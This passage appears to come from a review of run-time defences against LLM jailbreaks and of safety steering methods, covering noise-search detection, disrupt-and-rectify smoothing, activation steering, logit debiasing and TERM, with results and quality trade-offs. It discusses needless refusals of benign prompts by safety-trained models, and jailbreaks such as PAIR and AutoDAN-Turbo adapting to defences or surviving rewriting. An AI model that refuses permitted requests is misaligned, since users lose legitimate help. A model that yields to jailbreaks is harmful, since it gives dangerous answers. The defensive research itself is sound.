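Detection was weakest against AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in the set. The 100% detection rate for PAIR on Llama-2 means little, because PAIR never succeeded against that model in the researchers' main comparison. The quality scores hardly changed. On Vicuna-13B, AlpacaEval fell from 61.5 to 61.2 and IFEval stayed at 47.0, compared with 50.3 and 27.5 for RESTA at its stricter setting.

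The program has to search for a noise level because no single level works for every prompt. Lin and colleagues found that noise above about 20 on their scale often produced gibberish, for jailbreak and benign prompts alike. Below that level, refusals and unchanged answers alternated, so slightly stronger noise could turn a refusal back into a harmful answer. They had expected the gibberish, but they had also expected weak noise to change nothing and moderate noise to bring back refusals. Noise in deeper layers rarely produced a refusal.

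The researchers also looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each embedding disturbed by successful noise, and found that a few tokens kept recurring. For Qwen2.5, the most common was "aquarium", in 59% of cases. The program therefore first moves an embedding towards these tokens in small steps, then tries random strengths. Finding the tokens took about 30 GPU hours, and an operator may have to repeat this for each new model family.

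On jailbreak prompts, the search needed an average of 10.5 attempts on Vicuna, 2.7 on Llama-2 and 18 on Qwen2.5 to reach its full detection rate. A benign prompt normally uses every attempt allowed, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal. With a limit of 50, which was enough to detect about 90% of jailbreaks, an ordinary request therefore normally requires 50 extra runs of the model before the answer begins. Each run can stop as soon as the opening shows whether the model is refusing, and the program can do many runs in parallel. But 50 openings of 20 tokens still total 1,000 tokens, twice the length of a 500-token answer.

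Repeated attempts also make the method sensitive to rare refusals. If each attempt has an independent 0.02% chance of making the model refuse a benign prompt, 50 attempts give a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the chance is 5%, the rate is 92%. Most AlpacaEval and IFEval prompts are very unlikely to cause a refusal. A question about killing a process or a lethal dose of a medicine might be much more likely to cause one, and the published false-alarm rates don't cover such prompts separately. Users get no answer when there is a false alarm, so an operator should test these questions first.

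### Disrupting the prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method by the same team, which repairs the damaged copies before the model answers them. The program first makes random changes to the characters or words of each copy of the prompt. It then rewrites each copy in clean language, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarising or translating. The model answers the rewritten copies, and a judge sorts the replies into acceptances and refusals. If more than half are acceptances, the model answers the original prompt. Otherwise, the user gets one of the refusals.

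The rewriting operations come from *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. The program can choose among them at random or use a small network trained to pick the best one for each prompt. On Vicuna-7B, the results were:

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8 |
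| Rewriting only, random choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 25.2 |
| Rewriting only, trained choice | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4 |
| Disrupt and rectify, random choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5 |
| Disrupt and rectify, trained choice | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7 |

Most of the improvement over SmoothLLM comes from rewriting and choosing the operation well. When the choice of operation was trained, adding the disruption step lowered PAIR's success rate only from 22% to 20%. Every PAIR rate in the paper is an even percentage, which suggests a test of 50 prompts, so the difference may come from a single prompt.

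The IFEval scores are difficult to reconcile with the description of the method. If the model answers the original text of accepted prompts, the score should fall only when the program refuses a benign prompt. With the random choice, the score fell from 38.1 to 30.5, so the program would have had to refuse about one in five prompts that the model would otherwise have handled correctly. Alternatively, the test may have scored answers to rewritten prompts, since one of the paper's examples seems to show such an answer. An operator should find out which happened, because refusing a benign prompt is a very different failure from answering a slightly altered one.

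Rewriting can also restore the attack along with the rest of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues tested a related method that hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps. They argue that the visible part of a role-play prompt largely determines the missing part, so the model reconstructs the jailbreak. Attack success fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4.

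### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee in the title of the disrupt-and-rectify paper is a condition on single copies. To make the vote refuse a harmful prompt with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, it is enough that the model refuses each copy with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the bound is 89%. The exact formula for the vote requires only about 70%, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. With two copies the bound exceeds 100%, so it can't guarantee 95%.

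The theorem assumes that the copies are independent, which is reasonable because the program draws the changes separately. It also assumes that the model refuses each copy often enough, which is what an operator needs to know. The researchers assume that the chance of a refusal rises at least in proportion to the amount of disruption, but they give no way to know the rate of increase for a new attack in advance. For a fluent prompt that survives most edits, the rate could be close to zero. With 10% disruption and no mention of repair, PAIR still succeeded 72 to 78% of the time after character changes and 50 to 60% after word changes.

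The guarantee doesn't limit how often the program refuses benign prompts. This matters most for the faster version with two copies, which took 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.7 for ten copies and 0.7 with no defence. Because more than half of the replies must be acceptances, one refusal out of two is enough to reject a prompt. If each copy of a benign prompt has a 5% chance of being refused, the prompt would be rejected almost 10% of the time with two copies and almost never with ten. The speed comparison covers only attack success and running time, so it doesn't show whether the faster version refuses more benign prompts.

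### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that relies on adversarial prompts being fragile gives attackers a reason to look for more robust ones. Both 2026 papers test this by running existing attacks directly against the defended model, so the attacks can adjust to its refusals.

Against the noise search, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Vicuna-13B rose from 26% to 33%, and PAIR's rose from 0% to 2%. Against disrupt-and-rectify with the trained choice, PAIR's rate rose from 20% to 22% on Vicuna-7B and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Under the same treatment, PAIR's success rate against SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B also rose, from 55% to 63%.

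These increases are small, but the tests are fairly mild because the researchers reused general-purpose attacks instead of designing one around each defence's assumptions. They adapted only PAIR for disrupt-and-rectify, because the rewriting step blocks attacks that need gradients through the whole system. This makes the defence harder to attack with existing tools, but a prompt can still succeed without gradients if its harmful meaning survives the rewriting.

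## Choosing a strength and setting limits

Every suppression or noise method has at least one setting that the operator must choose, such as a penalty, a threshold or a noise level. Copying a published value is risky, because a strength that one model tolerates can ruin another model's text. A safer way is to test the exact model in this order:

1. Set the largest acceptable loss on benign prompts before running any test.
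2. Sweep the strength from zero until the text breaks, and measure safety and quality at each setting.
3. Discard every setting that another one beats on both safety and quality.
4. Put the remaining settings in order of strength and calculate what each further step costs. Stop when the next step costs more than it is worth.
5. Test the chosen setting on new prompts, with answers as long as users will get and with harmful and benign requests in realistic proportions.

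Setting the limit before testing stops the operator from adjusting it to fit a result that looks good. The limit should also cover more than one score, because RESTA's milder setting would have stayed within a five-point limit on AlpacaEval even though the model lost a third of its IFEval score.

### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The unaltered model gives a harmful answer to 12% of those. The operator has decided to spoil at most 2% of benign answers, and the sweep gives these invented results:

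| Setting | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmful answers prevented | Benign answers spoiled | Spoiled per harmful answer prevented, this step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 12% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mild | 8% | 40 | 1,998 (0.2%) | 50 |
| Medium | 5% | 70 | 9,990 (1%) | 266 |
| Strong | 4% | 80 | 39,960 (4%) | 2,997 |
| Another method | 6% | 60 | 14,985 (1.5%) | – |

The medium setting beats the other method on both counts, and the strong setting exceeds the limit, so the choice is between mild and medium. Medium spoils about 143 benign answers for each harmful one it prevents, but that average includes the step from no intervention to mild, which spoils fewer benign answers per harmful one prevented. Moving from mild to medium prevents 30 more harmful answers and spoils 7,992 more benign ones, or about 266 for each. An operator who would accept 143 but not 266 should choose the mild setting.

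The price is high because benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. In general, it is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,f\,s}{h\,c\,d}$$

where $h$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $f$ and $c$ are the shares of benign and harmful requests on which the method acts, $s$ is the share of those benign answers that it spoils, and $d$ is the drop in harmful answers on the harmful requests it acts on. A method that acts on everything has $f = c = 1$.

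A detector reduces $f$, which lowers the number of benign answers spoiled for each harmful answer prevented. If it catches every harmful request and flags only 2% of benign ones, the medium setting alters 19,980 benign answers and spoils about 200 of them, or 2.9 for each harmful answer prevented. This assumes that answers to flagged benign requests are no easier to spoil than others, but in practice these requests will often be questions about poisons or killing a process. If the method spoils 10% of the altered answers instead of 1%, the ratio rises to 29.

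The share of harmful requests matters just as much. With one harmful request in 100, medium strength without a detector would spoil 14 answers for each harmful one it prevented. With one in 10,000, it would spoil 1,428. A benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts would give a figure of 0.14, so operators need to estimate the share from their own logs.

The ratio of quality lost to harm prevented is also uncertain if the test is small. With 200 harmful prompts, a measured drop from 12% to 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 12.4 points, treating the two samples as independent. The ratio could be anywhere from about 80 to more than 600.

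### One budget for several methods

In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) used a fixed quality budget to compare methods that shift activations away from toxic language. Their own method, DSAS, adds a small classifier to each steered layer. The classifier is trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, and it scores how toxic each token's activations look, from 0 to 1. DSAS multiplies the shift by that score, so harmless text changes little.

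The researchers swept the strength from 0 to 10 and plotted toxicity against quality. They also compared the least toxic setting of each method that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered the MMLU score by at most 3%. The table shows toxicity, without and then with DSAS, for three existing steering methods:

| Steering method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
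| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAA | 13.7% → 8.6% | 4.5% → 3.5% | 14.2% → 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% → 11.8% | 7.0% → 3.2% | 18.8% → 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% → 4.0% | 6.5% → 2.3% | 15.6% → 12.8% |

DSAS removed more toxicity within the same budget in all nine comparisons. But the budget covers very little of what a reader would notice, because the researchers measured the altered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rather than on its own writing, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. They also chose each strength using the same toxicity score they reported, so all the figures are slightly optimistic.

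One of their demonstrations shows damage that such a budget can miss. They steered a model away from bananas and asked it to continue from "Once upon a time". The unaltered model began a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary CAA, the model wrote about computer programming. With DSAS, it still told a story about an old man, even at twice the strength.

### Why moderate strengths can be good value

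*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of how gains in alignment and losses in helpfulness grow with the strength of the steering. It covers methods that add a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength $r$, to the activations. The paper measures alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

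Their first theorem assumes that a flat boundary separates aligned from misaligned answers in the final layer, and that steering pushes towards the aligned side by a margin $\Delta$. Alignment is then at least

$$\tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

where $B_0$ is the alignment without steering and $\lambda$ converts the strength into a change in the final layer. Put more simply, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{2\Delta\lambda}$. The gain is roughly linear while the outcome is still uncertain, then flattens as misaligned answers become rare.

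The second theorem assumes that, on unrelated questions, the same push shifts the logits of the likely answers at random. Some wrong answers gain and others lose. As with Gaussian noise on the logits, the gains slightly outweigh the losses, and for small shifts the surplus is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. The combined weight of the wrong answers therefore grows with the square of the strength. If $P_0$ is the original probability of a correct answer, the new probability is at most

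$$\frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\epsilon)\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\sigma^2\beta^2 r^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the random shifts, $\epsilon$ is the total probability of all but the likely tokens, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question. With $T$ likely tokens, the bound holds with probability $1 - 2/T$, which is 80% for ten tokens.

In this example, a model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time and a correct one 80% of the time. Both $\Delta\lambda$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta$ are 0.5, which is within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data, and $\alpha(1-\epsilon)$ is 1.

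| Strength | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most | Points of correctness lost per point of alignment gained, this step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% | – |
| 1 | 48% | 78% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 71% | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 95% | 57% | 0.66 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 31% | 5.2 |

The last column shows why moderate steering can be worthwhile and strong steering rarely is. But the result depends on how many of the model's answers are aligned before steering. If 99% already were, the first unit of strength would guarantee a gain of only 0.6 points for the same two-point loss.

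The theorems don't prove that weak steering is safe. The second one gives only an upper bound on helpfulness, and the true value can be anywhere below it. The bound can also start well above the true value, since Wolf and colleagues report values of $\alpha$ no higher than 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, the bound in this example stays above 80% until the strength reaches 4.9, so the theorem doesn't imply any loss below that strength.

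The evidence that low strengths improve behaviour with little loss of performance therefore comes from their experiments, mainly with Llama 2 13B. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn average behaviour from negative to positive, while the probability of a correct MMLU answer fell only moderately. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero strength and fell slowly at first. However, the researchers steered the safety-trained version of the model towards harmful and racist answers. Those tests confirm the shape of the curve, but they don't measure how much steering towards safety helps a model that is already safe.

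Random noise lacks the direction that the first theorem requires. It pushes towards aligned answers as often as away from them, so the linear gain disappears while the quadratic loss remains. A logit penalty pushes in a known direction, but the second theorem doesn't describe its side effects, because they fall on the listed tokens rather than at random.

### Where the text collapses

The strength at which text breaks down varies widely between models. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) steered two small models with sparse autoencoders, which are add-on networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features. They found features that respond to profanity and insults and subtracted those features' directions from the activations. A strength of 1 meant subtracting as much as the feature's highest recorded activation, so the scale already adjusted for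 differences between models.

With constant steering, GPT-2 Small wrote almost nothing coherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma-2-2B stayed about as fluent as it was without steering up to 2.5, the highest strength tested, and its toxicity still fell to 0.11. Gemma is much larger and had a different type of autoencoder, and Goyal and colleagues say they can't tell which difference mattered. Steering only when a toxic feature was active largely kept GPT-2's text fluent, but it removed less toxicity.

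The collapse barely showed on standard benchmarks. At a strength of 2.5, GPT-2's largest fall on any of seven benchmarks was about 6%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge but had trouble choosing replacement words. Even if they are right, an operator who set a limit only on benchmark accuracy could approve a model that writes nonsense.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, chose a different strength for each model. Their method finds the directions in the last layer's activations that most affect the probability of toxic tokens, and the strength is the fraction of the activations it removes along those directions.

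| Model | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.4% → 31.4% | 7.7 → 9.2 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.6 | 39.3% → 25.9% | 9.0 → 12.2 | 36% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.9% → 36.2% | 13.4 → 15.3 | 15% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.3% → 53.9% | 30.0 → 30.2 | 0.5% |

Singh and colleagues call the increases on the Mistral models moderate, but the first three settings would all have exceeded the 5% budget from the DSAS comparison. This shows why it matters to choose the limit in advance.

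They suggest that GPT-2 Medium is too small for this kind of control, but the settings are a simpler explanation. The method removes a tenth of each of 1,024 directions, and GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 dimensions, so it just shrinks the whole vector. At most, this has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.11. An earlier editing method also cut the same model's toxicity to 24.5%, so small size alone can't be the obstacle.

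The effect of a given strength also depends on the layer. On Mistral-7B, perplexity stayed near its original level at many layers for strengths up to about 0.4. It rose sharply from about 0.7, especially when the researchers intervened in early and middle layers. They say in their main text that perplexity stayed below 10 at every layer and strength, but their more detailed results contradict this. They chose the strength and layer using ten-token continuations, so the chosen settings still need testing on long answers.

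In the same paper, intervening on Mistral-7B only when a classifier predicted a toxic token gave 28.6% toxicity and a perplexity of 8.6. Intervening at every token was worse on both measures, at 31.4% and 9.2, so that setting can be discarded however one weighs safety against fluency.

### Correcting too much suppression

A model can suppress too much even before the operator intervenes. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) found that safety training had raised the logits of words such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. The model had become more likely to refuse regardless of what the user asked.

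Their method, TSDI, measures this inclination and subtracts it. The researchers ran the model from before and after safety training on 500 random prompts. For each of the first 20 positions in the answer, they averaged the difference between the two versions' logits separately for each token. When the safety-trained model answers a real prompt, TSDI subtracts these averages from its logits.

Suppose safety training raises the logit of "Sorry" by 3 on random prompts. On a harmless question where "Sorry" had a probability of 1%, the same rise increases the probability to 17%, and subtracting 3 returns it to 1%. On a harmful question, the rise might be 8, which increases the probability of "Sorry" from 10% to 99.7%. Subtracting 3 leaves a rise of 5 and a probability of 94%. In this example, the correction removes most of the needless refusals but slightly reduces safety.

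In the main comparison, TSDI raised the model's win rate against an earlier version from 0.59 to 0.67 while safety scores stayed high. The share of answers without refusal phrases improved more than the win rate, because some answers lost their apologetic opening but remained unhelpful. Tran and colleagues tested only a copy of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, so the gain may differ in better-trained models.

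The same measurement could reveal excess suppression in a run-time method, although the researchers didn't test this. An operator has the logits with and without the intervention, so averaging the difference over random prompts would show which tokens the intervention favours regardless of context. Subtracting this average makes sense only for methods that respond to context, because the average for a fixed word penalty is the penalty itself, and subtracting it would cancel the penalty.

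### Limits for different uses

The same damage to individual tokens matters more in some kinds of text than in others. If an intervention makes one damaging change per 1,000 tokens, 18% of 200-token answers contain at least one. Most of those changes would only be clumsy words in a chat about holiday plans, but each one could be a bug in a program. To damage fewer than 1% of 200-token programs, the intervention would have to make less than one damaging change in about 20,000 tokens.

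The limits below are suggestions for a first test and don't come from experiments.

| Use | Most serious damage | Main check | Possible starting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A wrong symbol or name | Run each program's tests | One more failure per 100 programs |
| Medical information | A fluent answer with a wrong dose, or a refusal in an emergency | Clinicians compare the answers | No new dangerous error in 3,000 answers |
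| Fiction | Refusal of dark themes, repetition, loss of the plot | Readers compare whole stories | Readers prefer the altered version at least 45% of the time |
| Chat | Needless refusals | Benign prompts that look dangerous | One more refusal per 100 such prompts |

Code has the clearest test, so small losses are easy to detect. Medical information needs the strictest limit because readers may not notice an error. Even 3,000 medical answers without a new dangerous error only show that the rate of such errors is probably below one in 1,000.

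Mild noise does less harm in fiction than in code, because readers can accept odd word choices in a story. Suppressing a list of words does more harm to fiction, because a crime novel needs words like "kill" and "blood" throughout. A wrong word does the least harm in chat, where the user can ask again, but a refusal gives the user nothing to work with.

### Rare harms and ordinary answers

Some people argue that a large loss of quality is acceptable if it prevents rare but grave harms. In the million-request example, medium is worth choosing over mild if one harmful answer is more than 266 times as bad as one spoiled answer. Usable instructions for a weapon could easily be that much worse, but a swear word in a story could not. Averages can also hide the failures these people worry about. Tran and colleagues found that several models with good overall safety scores still often gave unsafe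 answers about adult content.

The weak point in the argument is that a harmful answer may not lead to harm. Tests count answers that a judge considers dangerous, but some of these contain mistakes or repeat what a search engine would find. If only one in ten prevented answers would have led to harm, the loss of text quality per harm prevented is ten times the loss per answer prevented.

Others object that damage to ordinary answers drives people to less safe tools. In the same example, the medium setting's entire benefit would disappear if about 16% of harmful requests moved to a tool that complies half the time, because each of those requests would be ten times as likely to succeed.

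Experiments on these methods often find that they damage ordinary answers, which supports the first half of this objection, but they hardly address the second half, that users will switch tools. The most dramatic damage was to CARE's contrastive decoding, which collapsed at full strength. Tran and colleagues also found that the only existing model with adequate safety in every category was less helpful than the model its safety training started from. But these experiments score answers to fixed prompts, so they can't show whether anyone switched tools. An operator could get better evidence by giving the altered model to a random group of users and comparing how many of them come back with how many other users do.

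The two views conflict less when the strength depends on the type of harm. An operator can accept a large loss of text quality to suppress instructions for weapons, but only a very small loss to suppress rude language. A single strength for both will be too weak for weapons instructions or too strong for rude language.

### From small open models to the systems of 2026

Most of the experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on a wider range of sizes within a single model family. The method, also called TERM, monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text. If the spread stays wider during the answer than it was for the prompt, TERM shrinks or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the activations.

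| Qwen3 model | Attacks stopped | Benign but sensitive prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 52.6% → 73.1% | 21.6% → 22.5% |
| 1.7B | 44.6% → 87.0% | 12.6% → 12.1% |
| 4B | 55.9% → 77.9% | 6.3% → 6.2% |
| 8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
| 14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| 32B | 80.0% → 84.6% | 2.0% → 2.5% |

The gain was largest at 1.7 billion parameters. The three largest models gained only 2 to 6 points, partly because they already stopped more attacks. At 14 billion, TERM more than doubled the rate of needless refusals, although it had barely changed that rate at 8 billion. This increase would not have been expected from tests on the smaller models alone.

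The best layer to monitor also varied across the nine models that Dang and colleagues compared. It was usually in the early to middle layers, but the exact depth differed. Models from the same family were more alike, so it is reasonable to start the search on a smaller model from the same family, but not to rely on that result alone.

The general pattern has somewhat wider support than the specific numbers. Wolf and colleagues point to similar trends in Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. There are few published sweeps of these methods on the leading systems of 2026, because outside researchers usually can't change those systems' activations or all of their logits.

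A strength chosen on a small open model would probably be too high for a current system, for two reasons. A system that already refuses most attacks has fewer harmful answers left to prevent, so more text quality is lost for each one prevented. Current systems also write longer answers and carry out tasks in many steps, so small errors can build up more. However, a more capable system can give more dangerous help when it does fail, which could justify a greater loss of quality.
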